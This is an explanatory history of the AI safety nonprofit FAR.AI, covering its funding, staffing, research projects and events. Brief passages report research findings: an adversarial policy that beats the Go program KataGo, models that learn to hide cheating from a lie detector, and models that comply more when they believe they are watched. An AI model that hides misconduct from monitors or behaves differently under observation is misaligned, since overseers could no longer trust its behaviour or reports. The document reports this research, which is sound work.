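# How FAR.AI grew from an engineering support fund into a research lab

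## The Fund for Alignment Research in 2022: engineers for other people's projects

FAR.AI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researches the safety and security of artificial intelligence, works to get AI developers and governments to use the results, and runs events and grants for other researchers. It began in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research, with a narrower role. The Fund hired engineers and communications staff to work on projects that other AI safety researchers had thought up.

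AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Much of it is experimental, and the experiments take a lot of engineering. For example, to test whether a language model (a program trained to predict text, like those behind chatbots) learns better from written criticism than from numerical scores, a researcher has to write the training code, prepare the data, run the model many times on expensive processors and fix the bugs. A large company has engineers for this work, but a doctoral student mostly does it alone, and a professor mostly relies on doctoral students.

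Grantmakers had noticed the problem well before 2022. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $250,000 for machine learning engineers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley, in Good Ventures' January 2019 grant notice *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers*. Conversations with professors and students had persuaded Open Philanthropy's staff that CHAI would make more progress with more engineering support. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report included $48,000 for two engineers at CHAI, Cody Wild and Steven Wang. Evan Hubinger, who assessed that grant, thought it would be a great waste if CHAI's researchers spent much of their time on engineering with no bearing on alignment. He worried that a bad engineer can be worse than none, but thought the risk smaller where engineers work mostly on their own,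 since they have less chance to add bad code to a shared program.

One of the people Hubinger consulted was Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at CHAI who had found the two borrowed engineers' work helpful. Gleave was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, but he did not vote on this grant. In the same round he assessed a new laboratory that David Krueger was starting at Cambridge and found a related shortage of computing hardware, with about two graphics processors per student, spread across small machines. A student told him that this limited which experiments people could run and wasted their time. A year later, Gleave helped launch an organisation to lend out engineers.

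Ethan Perez, a doctoral student at New York University, had tried hiring people himself. His *Language Model Alignment Research Internships* offered $70 an hour for full-time remote work starting in early 2022, on projects of four to eight months that he expected to end in a published paper. He called the jobs internships, but he wanted strong software engineers who could, for instance, pick out the good text from petabytes of web pages. Open Philanthropy recommended $425,800 for salaries and equipment so that Perez could hire and supervise four engineers. That is $106,450 per engineer, or about 38 weeks of full-time work at $70 an hour if none of it went on equipment.

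Good Ventures, the foundation that pays many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the recipient of this money as the "Language Model Safety Fund". Open Philanthropy's site lists the same grant under the name Fund for Alignment Research, so at least part of the Fund started out as a single student's hiring budget.

### What the Fund offered

Gleave announced the Fund in July 2022 in a post called *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're Hiring!)*. He gave two reasons for starting it. Many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution behind them and no way to recruit, and many talented people who wanted to work on AI safety could not find a first job in it. An engineer on a six-month contract with the Fund would speed up a researcher's project while learning the field under someone experienced.

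The engineers were to start in one of three areas:

- In reward and imitation learning, where a system learns a task from people's judgements or demonstrations, they would write reliable standard versions of the main algorithms, so that researchers could compare new methods against them.
- In language, they would train models on written feedback and build datasets.
- In adversarial robustness, they would search for weaknesses in systems that already beat people at a narrow task, such as KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

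The first of these is a good example of work that students have little reason to do, since standard implementations are useful to everybody but rarely earn anyone a doctorate. One such package, "imitation", came out in September 2022 and is listed with the publications on *Scott Emmons*, FAR.AI's page for another of the Fund's leaders. It contains three algorithms for imitation learning, three for inferring a goal from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) and one for learning from people's choices between options.

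The Fund also wanted freelance communications specialists to help researchers with technical writing, graphics, talks and websites for 10 to 40 hours a week. The specialists would get co-authorship or an acknowledgement, so that they could build a portfolio.

The Fund mainly helped the people who ran it. Gleave named four leaders: Perez, who had just finished his doctorate; himself and Emmons, both doctoral candidates at UC Berkeley; and Claudia Shi, a doctoral candidate at Columbia University. The Fund was then focused on these leaders' research agendas, but it was also trying out collaborations with Krueger's laboratory and that of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley. A job advertisement from the same month, *Operations Manager* (2022), adds several individual researchers in universities and industry to the trial collaborations. It puts the staff at the equivalent of six full-time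 people. According to the advertisement, the Fund chose these partners because it liked their research and because their needs differed enough to test the model in a range of situations.

It was a sensible way to start, but it makes the early signs of demand hard to interpret, since the four researchers had set up the organisation because they needed engineers themselves. The results Gleave could already point to in July also came from the leaders' own projects. They included a method for training language models on written feedback and a public competition to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get better at predicting text, both of which Perez had listed in his own advertisement. The Fund had shown that it could staff its leaders' projects, but only the trials could show whether it could do as well for other researchers.

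The Fund paid for the engineers' work from its general funding, so recipients paid nothing. It planned to charge heavy users later, at cost. These partners could pay from an existing grant, or the Fund would help them raise the money. Under Gleave's plan, if demand exceeded the team's capacity, the Fund would prioritize the agendas it considered most promising.

That rule is important because it shows that the Fund meant to judge the research, whereas a pure service provider could have accepted projects in the order they arrived or charged for its help. Judging research is a large part of what a laboratory's leaders do. Later in 2022, Gleave wrote that the Fund might one day bring some or all research leads in-house.

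### Operations or a technical team

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) already helped academics with hiring, and Gleave expected to serve many of the same people. Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. It is a charity that gives free services to university research groups working on threats to humanity's survival. *BERI is seeking new collaborators (2022)* (2022), its call for applications that year, lists services that include buying equipment, food and software, keeping an Uber account for travel, and hiring experts for research support. A charity can often do these things faster than a university.

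Gleave wrote that BERI provided "operations as a service" and the Fund "a technical team as a service". Either could put an engineer on an academic's project, and both of the earlier grants for engineers at CHAI went through BERI. But BERI hired people mainly at a partner's request, while the Fund recruited, trained and managed its own team and lent out that team's time.

The second arrangement removes much more of the work for a doctoral student. A student who has never hired an engineer does not have to judge applicants, and does not have to find the engineer another task when the project ends, because the engineer can move to another partner. It should also help with Hubinger's worry about bad engineers, if the Fund was better than its partners at judging them. The Fund has to do all that work instead, which means keeping the team busy between projects and having managers who understand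 the research.

The other two differences were less clear-cut. BERI worked mainly with whole laboratories and the Fund with individuals, though Gleave expected that distinction to blur, and BERI's 2022 call was already open to individual researchers at universities. He also called the Fund the more opinionated of the two, by which he meant the rationing rule. The comparison seems to have been friendly. A reader who had checked the passage on BERI for Gleave before he posted it commented that it was accurate, and FAR.AI's tax data for 2023 lists Bernath as unpaid.

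### What one engineer cost

The Fund advertised a rate of $50 to $100 an hour for engineers, depending on experience and location, on renewable contracts of 6 to 12 months. At 40 hours a week, a full-time engineer cost $52,000 to $104,000 for six months and twice that for a year. These figures exclude work travel, equipment, and the time spent recruiting and supervising the engineer. The Fund would also consider people for as little as 20 hours a week.

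Gleave's own reports for the Long-Term Future Fund suggest how far out of reach this was. One describes an Oxford doctoral student with a stipend of £15,000 a year, then about $21,000. Hiring one engineer for a year cost five to ten times that. The $48,000 for CHAI's two engineers would have paid for one engineer for 24 weeks at the Fund for Alignment Research's lowest rate.

In the same report, Gleave estimated what he would pay for an extra hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time. He would be very glad to pay $50, would lean towards paying $100, and would lean against paying $200, though he said the right figure could easily be four times higher or lower, depending on the person. The Fund's range for engineers a year later was also $50 to $100 an hour, possibly by coincidence. An engineer's hour isn't equivalent to a researcher's, but by Gleave's estimates the service was worth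 buying if an hour of engineering helped a project about as much as an extra hour from a junior researcher.

Total spending is harder to estimate because communications staff earned less, starting at $30 an hour. Paying six full-time people $50 an hour would cost $624,000 a year, close to the $625,000 that Open Philanthropy granted in December 2022 (*FAR AI — General Support (2022)*).

Everyone at the Fund was a contractor, partly for legal reasons. The Fund was a project of Players Philanthropy Fund, an established charity, and not yet an organisation in its own right. The charity received the Fund's money and handled its administration, an arrangement known as fiscal sponsorship. According to the *Operations Manager* advertisement, the terms did not allow the Fund to employ people directly. It could pay contractors abroad but could not offer a visa to anyone who wanted to move to Berkeley.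 The leaders and other staff had been sharing the recruitment, accounts and purchasing, and the operations manager would be the first person hired to take these over.

### Who founded it, and when

FAR.AI dates its inception to July 2022 in its end-of-year review, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). Its funding began earlier. When Open Philanthropy recommended another $463,693 over 18 months for Perez's projects, it described the grant as a follow-up to its October 2021 support, which is almost certainly the $425,800 for the four engineers. According to FAR.AI's financial disclosures page, *We are committed to transparency*, it incorporated as a nonprofit in October 2022, after operating for most of that year as a project of Players Philanthropy Fund.

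The list of founders has changed. In July 2022 the Fund's leaders were Perez, Gleave, Emmons and Shi, though the operations advertisement lists the first three as advisers and Shi as a partner whose work the Fund supported. Today FAR.AI gives the title of co-founder to Gleave, its chief executive, and Karl Berzins, its president. It also credits Emmons, now at Google DeepMind, with co-founding it.

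Neither of the July 2022 documents mentions Berzins. His official biography, *Karl Berzins*, lists him as head of strategy and acting chief operating officer at Advanced Navigation, an Australian robotics company, before FAR.AI, but doesn't date the move. The earliest dated record of him is the 2023 tax data in Lucidodata's *FAR AI INC*, which lists him as an officer paid about $161,000. Siviq, another site that republishes tax filings, gives his title as Chief Operating Officer. The Fund had nobody whose job was operations in July 2022, so he most likely arrived after the launch, and "co-founder" probably refers to the independent nonprofit formed that October. Perez and Shi led the project that preceded it. On that reading, both lists are right, one for the nonprofit and the other for the earlier project.

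Gleave told the founding story in an October 2023 podcast interview with Soroush Pour, *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave*. By then FAR.AI's stated purpose had changed. Pour's notes for the episode describe the organisation as a place for research that is too resource-intensive for academia and not ready for commercialisation, with no mention of a hiring pipeline. Further down, the notes list an "agency model to support AI safety researchers" among Gleave's ideas for impact, along with a consumer report on the safety of AI models and a shared computing cluster.

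## How research moved in-house

Later in 2022, Gleave wrote in an online forum comment that the Fund didn't have a research agenda "per se" but aimed to incubate other people's. A few agendas already had large teams, mostly in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and in training models on people's ratings of their answers. Many other ideas had one to three people each. Gleave thought a lot of these could use a bigger team, but the major organisations had good reason to concentrate on their own ideas.

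The Fund planned to have its technical team support outside research leads, who would choose the questions and direct the projects, and to invest more in whatever worked. Gleave thought the demand so far showed that researchers wanted this service, but he expected to adjust it, perhaps by bringing research leads in-house.

The move in-house took about a year. By December 2023, according to *What's New at FAR.AI*, the organisation did most of its research in-house. It had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff: Gleave and Berzins in leadership, five technical staff, three people in operations and one and a half in communications. It reported 13 papers since July 2022.

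Outside collaborators did a good part of the work on the thirteen papers, a large number for five technical staff. *2023 Alignment Research Updates*, which FAR.AI published in November 2023, describes about a dozen projects and credits most of them to a named person or team. Tony Wang of MIT led the best-known one, the attack on the Go program KataGo. Emmons, a Berkeley doctoral candidate when the Fund launched, led a study of whether a language model's internal representations reflect common-sense moral judgements. Most of the work was done in-house, but some of the people choosing the questions still had their main jobs elsewhere.

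The Fund for Alignment Research, which had always used the initials FAR, also changed its name during this period. By June 2023 its researchers were signing papers as "FAR AI", as in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). A year later, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) used "FAR.AI". Open Philanthropy's page for its December 2022 grant has "FAR AI", which would suggest an earlier change, but the funder may have updated the name later. The new name dropped the word "Fund", which no longer suited an organisation that mostly did its own research.

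### Choosing what to work on

FAR.AI published two versions of its rule for choosing research agendas in late 2023. In November it wanted agendas that were too large for individual academic or independent researchers but "too early-stage" to interest most companies. In December it changed the second condition to say that an agenda should not be "aligned with the interests of for-profit organizations".

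These conditions differ slightly. A company may well adopt an early-stage idea once someone has shown that it works, so FAR.AI could hand it over and move on. Companies may never adopt an idea that doesn't serve their interests, however well it works, in which case FAR.AI would have to keep paying for it or persuade someone to require it. FAR.AI didn't comment on the difference, so it may have meant the same thing both times.

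The rule determines which agendas qualify but doesn't rank them. To choose among them, FAR.AI used what it called a portfolio, starting work in several directions and scaling up the most successful. It contrasted this with laboratories that bet on one direction. Focusing on one direction lets everyone share tools and expertise, but most of the work may be wasted if that direction is wrong. A portfolio limits that waste but makes teams smaller. In late 2023 FAR.AI had three areas: robustness (how systems hold up under attack or in unfamiliar situations), learning people's values from their feedback, and evaluating models. It had five technical staff, an average of fewer than two per area.

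A portfolio also works only if someone cuts the weak projects. Both 2023 reviews describe projects that FAR.AI was pleased with or had just begun, and neither names one it gave up, so it is hard to tell how strictly FAR.AI applied the method.

### The inverse scaling competition

Two of the examples in Gleave's 2022 comment became well-known papers. They show different mixtures of inside and outside work.

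One was the competition that Perez had advertised before the Fund launched. It offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. Such failures could become more serious in future, larger models.

Ian McKenzie, the paper's first author, was at both FAR AI and New York University, as was Perez, the last author, when he did the work. In this field the first author usually does most of the work and the last usually supervises, so McKenzie probably ran the project under Perez. Of the ten authors who had not submitted a winning task, four did their part at FAR AI and most of the others came from New York University.

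The engineering was also divided among several groups. DeepMind staff ran the tests on DeepMind's models, Anthropic lent models, and volunteers reviewed the entries. Open Philanthropy provided the prize money, which Gleave, Berzins and two colleagues at FAR AI applied for and paid out. This was close to the service the Fund had advertised, because the research question came from Perez and his university colleagues, while FAR AI supplied some of the researchers and much of the administration.

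Each entrant submitted a task made up of at least 300 examples, with results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then tried the task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which kept entrants from tuning it to the quirks of one model family. Training the largest models had taken more than 100,000 times as much computing power as training the smallest.

The competition drew 99 submissions in two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each, a total of $55,000 from a possible $250,000. The organisers awarded no second or grand prizes. Many of the tasks showed inverse scaling, but McKenzie and colleagues thought none had demonstrated serious real-world consequences convincingly enough.

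In one winning task, the model had to judge whether somebody had been right to take a bet. The prompt began with ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. It then described a bad bet that happened to win, with a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of earning $5. Small models guessed at random. Many larger ones picked up the misleading pattern and judged the bet by its outcome. In another task, models had to give a famous quotation a new ending, and the larger ones were more likely to repeat the original.

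McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes: memorised text overriding the instructions, imitation of flaws in the training text, an easier task that the model confuses with the real one, and misleading examples in the prompt.

Many of the trends didn't last. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), a team including Jason Wei tested larger models and found that performance on six of the eleven winning tasks fell at first and then recovered. McKenzie and colleagues counted seven, though they noted that on three of these the larger models still did worse than small ones. Adding one worked example to the prompt flattened or reversed the decline on all eleven. But on one task, performance improved at first and then got worse. The competition therefore found few lasting weaknesses in large models, and its more useful result was that trends among small models can be a poor guide to how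 larger ones perform.

### The attack on KataGo

In the other project, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied whether a program that plays far better than any human can still have a weakness that an opponent could reliably exploit. They chose KataGo for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

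According to the paper's contribution statement, Michael Dennis at UC Berkeley inspired the project by finding a board position that confused KataGo. Wang invented the main algorithm and ran many of the experiments, with funding from a centre at the Broad Institute. Gleave, then at both Berkeley and FAR AI, managed the project and wrote the core of the paper. Four others listed FAR AI as an affiliation: Tom Tseng, who ran many of the tests; Nora Belrose, who built simpler attacks for comparison and a defence for KataGo; Joseph Miller, who made the website; and Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert, who was also at McGill University. The Fund's engineers were again working on a project that an outsider helped to lead, but this time Gleave, the Fund's future chief executive, was the other leader.

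KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The researchers trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network for its response to a position, but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

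The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and tried again. The second adversary exploited a stranger weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, at which the researchers estimated KataGo to be much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

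The adversary played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. Pelrine studied its games and learned to carry out the attack by hand, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat almost anyone.

Training the second adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, or about six years. A student with two processors, roughly what Gleave had found at Krueger's Cambridge laboratory in 2021, would have needed three years to do it. The project is a good example of an agenda too large for an individual researcher, and few companies would have paid to find a weakness in a board game program.

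### Trying to defend Go programs

After an early version of the paper came out, KataGo's developers began to start a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly:

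- KataGo's developers continued their own approach, adding more example positions. A new version of the ring attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network when it searched 65,536 positions per move. A different adversary found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with much less search.
- The researchers ran nine rounds of an arms race, training KataGo against each adversary and then training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The last adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Another, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096.
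- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. This program beat Go professionals in two games out of three, but it lost 78% of its games to an adversary using the ring attack.

Every defence made attacks harder to mount, and attacks the defenders had already seen were easy to block, but no defence held up against a newly trained adversary. The third result is the most informative, because KataGo's developer had suspected that the type of network was to blame. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likelier cause, since a program that only plays itself is unlikely to explore odd positions. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

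Over two papers on the same question, most of the work passed from an outside researcher to FAR.AI's staff. Tseng, one of the engineers in 2022, was first author of the second paper and wrote most of the code. McLean, also at FAR.AI, drafted the text from the technical contributors' notes, much as the Fund's communications specialists were meant to do. Gleave managed the project again. Wang, who had built the original attack, was one of three advisers. FAR.AI employed Tseng, McLean and Gleave and paid for their work from its unrestricted funds, whereas in 2022 everybody at the Fund had been a contractor.

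Researchers also pursued other questions from the 2023 update beyond a single paper. That year Adrià Garriga-Alonso began studying how neural networks learn to plan. FAR.AI's profile of its chief executive, Adam Gleave, lists two papers from this work, dated July 2024 and December 2025, about a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the second, the researchers reported that the network forms a plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. Gleave, Niki Howe and others had set out to learn whether language models become harder to attack as they grow. In July 2024 they reported that training against attacks helps a great deal, but size alone does not. Much of FAR.AI's other work in 2024 and 2025 tested whether the safeguards on language models withstand deliberate misuse and whether models learn to evade oversight.

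By then FAR.AI had its own research agendas, and Gleave was closely involved in them. FAR.AI counted 12 papers for the year in its *2024 Year in Review* (2024), and Gleave's profile lists six from 2024. Half of the 16 papers on his profile for 2024 and 2025 are labelled "Robustness", which was also the subject of the KataGo project. If FAR.AI had a main research area, it was probably robustness, although a list of Gleave's own papers will lean towards his interests.

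### Projects that Perez mentored

Part of the old arrangement continued. In January 2024, just after FAR.AI had reported doing most of its research in-house, Open Philanthropy recommended $645,750 to the organization for the research expenses of several alignment projects by independent researchers, with Perez as their mentor. The page for a follow-up grant, Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (2024)* (2024), gives that date and describes a further $2.4 million for the same purpose, with the same mentor.

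Together the two grants come to just over $3 million, almost five times the general support grant of December 2022. Some of the money paid to FAR.AI, as with these grants, was not for its own research agendas.

With the 2024 grants, as in 2022, FAR.AI received the money while someone outside its staff guided the research. In 2021 Open Philanthropy had paid for four engineers whom Perez would hire and supervise, but the 2024 grants were for independent researchers whom he would mentor. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the 2024 grants don't mention FAR.AI's engineers. FAR.AI may have provided little beyond administration and computing, which would make its role closer to the "operations as a service" that Gleave had associated with BERI than to that of a technical team.

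### Why the model changed

FAR.AI has not published a reason for the change. Three explanations seem plausible. Each is based on some documented facts, but the connection between those facts and the change is inferred.

Perez's move to Anthropic may be one reason research moved in-house. By June 2023 his affiliations included Anthropic, which had its own engineers. The Fund had grown partly out of his hiring budget, so his departure probably removed one of the main users of its engineers. But he was still mentoring projects through FAR AI in 2024, and his move doesn't explain why other research leads came in-house.

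There is little evidence for the second possibility, that FAR.AI found it hard to choose among other people's agendas. The Fund had planned from the start to favour the agendas it found most promising, and in December 2023 FAR.AI wrote that it wished it could help with more agendas but that its researchers and engineers had limited time. That shows a shortage of staff rather than difficulty choosing. The trials with Krueger's and Steinhardt's laboratories might have shown whether choosing was hard, but neither of the 2023 reviews reports how they went.

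The best-supported explanation is that Gleave finished his doctorate. His website, *Adam Gleave*, dates the degree to 2022, and he was still a doctoral candidate that July. In the forum comment he called himself a board member of the Fund, and by October 2023 he was its chief executive. Once he worked there full time, his agenda was in-house by definition, although he was still choosing the questions. Some of the shift may therefore reflect only his change of job.

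That can't have been the whole explanation, because FAR.AI was also looking for more people like him. In 2022 the Fund had advertised for engineers to work on other researchers' ideas. In late 2023 FAR.AI hoped to add up to five technical staff within a year and was particularly eager to hire senior engineers and research scientists "with a vision for a novel agenda".

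## Coworking, events, grants and sponsored projects

When FAR.AI's engineers began working mainly on its own projects, it found other ways to help outside researchers. From 2023 it offered them desks in Berkeley, invitations to workshops, administration for projects with no legal entity of their own and, later, grants. This support takes little of its engineers' time, which was in short supply. Operations and events staff do most of the work, so FAR.AI has hired for those roles. In *From Discovery to Deployment*, a newsletter from about January 2026, it welcomed a manager for the coworking space and two managers for programmes and events.

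### Coworking at FAR.Labs

FAR.AI opened FAR.Labs, a shared office in downtown Berkeley, in March 2023. By October, when it began taking open applications, about 30 people worked there. Most belonged to four anchor organisations, which FAR.AI did not name, and the rest were independent researchers and small teams. FAR.AI wanted to add one to three organisations and a few individuals to reach 40 to 50 members, and had 40 by December. Members have to work on AI safety or something close to it, which can include advocacy and fundraising. *Programs*, FAR.AI's overview of these services, lists QURI, a nonprofit that builds forecasting tools, as a member.

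Members get a desk with a large monitor and lunch and dinner every day, and they can use the meeting rooms and a 50-person event space. Visitors can stay free for up to four weeks. Since January 2024, FAR.Labs has hosted a weekly seminar, which FAR.AI streams to people elsewhere.

The office saves a team of three the time it would spend leasing, furnishing and catering its own space, which could help its research. Members who eat lunch together may also get advice and start collaborations that they wouldn't have otherwise. FAR.AI hoped for both benefits, but its published figures cover membership and don't include the number of collaborations.

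FAR.AI intended the office to cover its own costs. In October 2023 it was running at cost or at a slight loss, with members' dues covering daily expenses and grants covering programmes, visitors and workshops. Open Philanthropy had supported the office from the start with a grant of $280,000, according to Good Ventures. In 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended another $1.7 million over three years, or about $567,000 a year. That is roughly $14,000 a year for each of 40 members, a large sum for an office meant to run on dues. The money may have paid for visitors and programmes, or the dues may have fallen short. Good Ventures gives only the grant's general purpose, and FAR.AI still describes its long-term memberships as priced to cover operating costs.

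The second grant was six times the size of the first, so Open Philanthropy was presumably happy with the first year. The increase is the closest thing to an outside evaluation of FAR.Labs, but Open Philanthropy gave no reasons for it.

### The Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI's best-known events are the Alignment Workshops, where invited researchers spend a day or two on talks, discussion groups and private meetings. Researchers from AI companies and universities organised the pilot in San Francisco in February 2023, according to *Past Events*. FAR.AI hosted the next one in New Orleans that December. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) lists 149 participants, a keynote by the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, 12 longer talks and 25 short ones. More than 500 people came to the evening social.

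The series has since moved around the world. The attendance figures below are FAR.AI's own, mostly from the summaries in *News*.

| Workshop | Date | Held beside | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | February 2023 | – | 80 |
| New Orleans | December 2023 | NeurIPS | 149 |
| Vienna | July 2024 | ICML | – |
| Santa Cruz, California | October 2024 | – | – |
| Singapore | April 2025 | ICLR | over 150 |
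| San Diego | December 2025 | NeurIPS | over 300 |
| London | March 2026 | – | over 200 |
| Seoul | July 2026 | ICML | nearly 200 |

Holding a workshop alongside one of the main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) makes it easy to attract people who wouldn't cross an ocean for a safety event but might arrive a day early for one. FAR.AI ran two workshops a year until 2025. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it announced that it would run three a year and scheduled the third 2026 workshop for the Bay Area that winter.

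In its announcement for the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI says the series aims to help participants understand the risks of advanced AI and identify promising directions for research and coordination. It posts recordings of the talks on YouTube, so the main benefit of an invitation is spending time with the other participants. The workshop is off the record by default, which should make it easier for people at companies to admit that a method isn't working.

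FAR.AI's recap, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes two talks that suggest what a participant might have learned. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI had trained models with a penalty for triggering a lie detector that reads their internal states. Increasing the penalty mostly taught the models to hide their cheating, although some settings did produce honest work. Lu Wang of the University of Michigan had studied models' outward behaviour and found that they complied with instructions more often when they thought someone was watching, and that the difference grew with the stated chance of being watched. A researcher about to abandon one kind of test for the other would have learned that both can fail once a model has a reason to beat them. Many in the audience would have come across these finished results eventually, so the workshop contributed only what people learned sooner or from each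 other.

The most detailed account of that part is *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), written after the London event by a newcomer to the field with a background in physics and industry. It reports that applicants had to explain what they wanted to learn and whom they hoped to meet. FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of those who applied from the newcomer's fellowship programme in Cambridge.

The newcomer was working on how to tell whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge or only stopped showing it. In three or four private meetings a day, and over coffee and meals, the newcomer kept asking why most researchers study a model's activations, which change with every input, rather than its weights, which stay fixed. Some people defended activations. Others asked what exactly the project was trying to find out, which helped more than an answer would have. Two people independently recommended the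 same expert, who went through the project as if reviewing a paper. Another researcher suggested collaborating after the fellowship.

If most guests have two days like that, the workshops are probably worth holding. But this is only one person's account, and it was written in the same month, too soon to tell whether the collaboration happened or the project improved.

FAR.AI itself offers weaker evidence. Tan cites "positive feedback from attendees" in New Orleans and calls the workshop a catalyst that brought AI alignment into the mainstream, but gives no survey results. *Past Events* has three positive testimonials, but two are from Bengio and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who had both spoken at the workshops. The third is from Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin, who rated the workshop the most productive academic event per unit of time. FAR.AI's recaps of the London and Seoul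 workshops summarise the talks but don't report what participants did afterwards.

FAR.AI could collect better evidence without much difficulty. Because it turns applicants away, it could wait a year after its decisions, then ask those it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected what they were working on and with whom.

### Smaller workshops and who pays

The results of narrower events are easier to trace. In April 2024 FAR.AI brought together scientists in Berkeley who wanted quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems, and the meeting led to a joint position paper on what they called "Guaranteed Safe AI". They had arrived at similar ideas independently, so the workshop probably helped them combine the ideas rather than come up with them. In February 2026 about 25 researchers met in San Francisco to discuss how to detect deception by AI systems. According to FAR.AI's newsletter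 *The Deception Problem*, they aimed to identify where the field agreed and disagreed, including on the criteria for a good detection method.

FAR.AI also co-hosted larger events. In April 2026, it and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, drew 200 people to a conference on AI control, the study of how to limit the damage from an AI system that is trying to subvert its safeguards. A month later, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety gathered over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders could check claims about an AI system without full access to it.

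Open Philanthropy has paid for at least part of this. Its *FAR AI — AI Field Building* records a two-year grant of $1.8 million, awarded in April 2024, for events, outreach and other programmes. FAR.AI lists about a dozen events in those two years, apart from the weekly seminar. If the grant had covered all of them and nothing else, it would have paid about $150,000 per event. The actual cost per event could be higher, since co-hosts and other funders may have contributed, or lower, since the grant was also for outreach.

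These events also serve FAR.AI's own research. In *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, the organisation writes that its convenings and grantmaking "build a broader research field around our initial ideas", whereas the 2022 service started from other researchers' ideas. In practice, the workshops go beyond FAR.AI's ideas. About two dozen people spoke or sat on panels in Seoul, and only three of them worked at FAR.AI. One of the others, Iulian Serban of the nonprofit LawZero, argued that nobody can make today's systems safe by patching or steering them, which challenges much of what FAR.AI does.

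### Policy conferences in Washington

In 2025 FAR.AI started a second series, for people who write or influence laws. It held the first Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference in Washington on May 31 and June 1 with three think tanks: the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for a New American Security and RAND. More than 150 people came. *FAR.AI 2025 Q2* (2025) lists Bill Foster, a member of Congress, and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, among the speakers.

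The Alignment Workshops mostly connect researchers, whereas this conference is meant to inform policymakers about what is technically possible. Topics in 2025 included secure facilities for testing AI models and devices that track the location of advanced chips, which would make a ban on exporting those chips easier to enforce.

The second conference, in March 2026, drew over 200 people. FAR.AI wrote in its summary that, in nearly every talk, the tools policymakers rely on to govern AI were falling behind the demands on them. FAR.AI has scheduled a third Washington conference for April 2027 and a first European one in Brussels for February. Its figures for the conferences, like those for the workshops, measure attendance. Its summaries of the two conferences don't name a bill or regulation that someone changed because of what they heard there, which would be evidence that the conferences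 worked.

### The Safe AI Forum and other sponsored projects

In 2023 FAR.AI became the fiscal sponsor of a new group, the Safe AI Forum, as another charity had sponsored FAR.AI in 2022. The Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where scientists from China, the West and elsewhere try to agree on how to prevent catastrophes from AI.

Three dialogues took place while the Forum was part of FAR.AI. At the first, in October 2023, prominent Chinese and Western scientists proposed a joint strategy for reducing the risks. The second, co-hosted by the Beijing Academy of AI in Beijing in March 2024, called for red lines, meaning things that no developer should let AI systems do. The third, in Venice that September, called for preparations in case of a catastrophe. FAR.AI lists the Turing Award winners Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants in both 2024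 dialogues.

According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), FAR.AI helped incubate the Safe AI Forum with its institutional and strategic expertise, and both sides always intended the arrangement to be temporary. Once the Forum had its own tax-exempt charity status, the two teams transferred its activities to the new organisation, and they announced in May 2025 that the transfer was complete. Gleave joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity. The organisations still work together, and Forum staff member Isabella Duan moderated a governance panel in Seoul in 2026.

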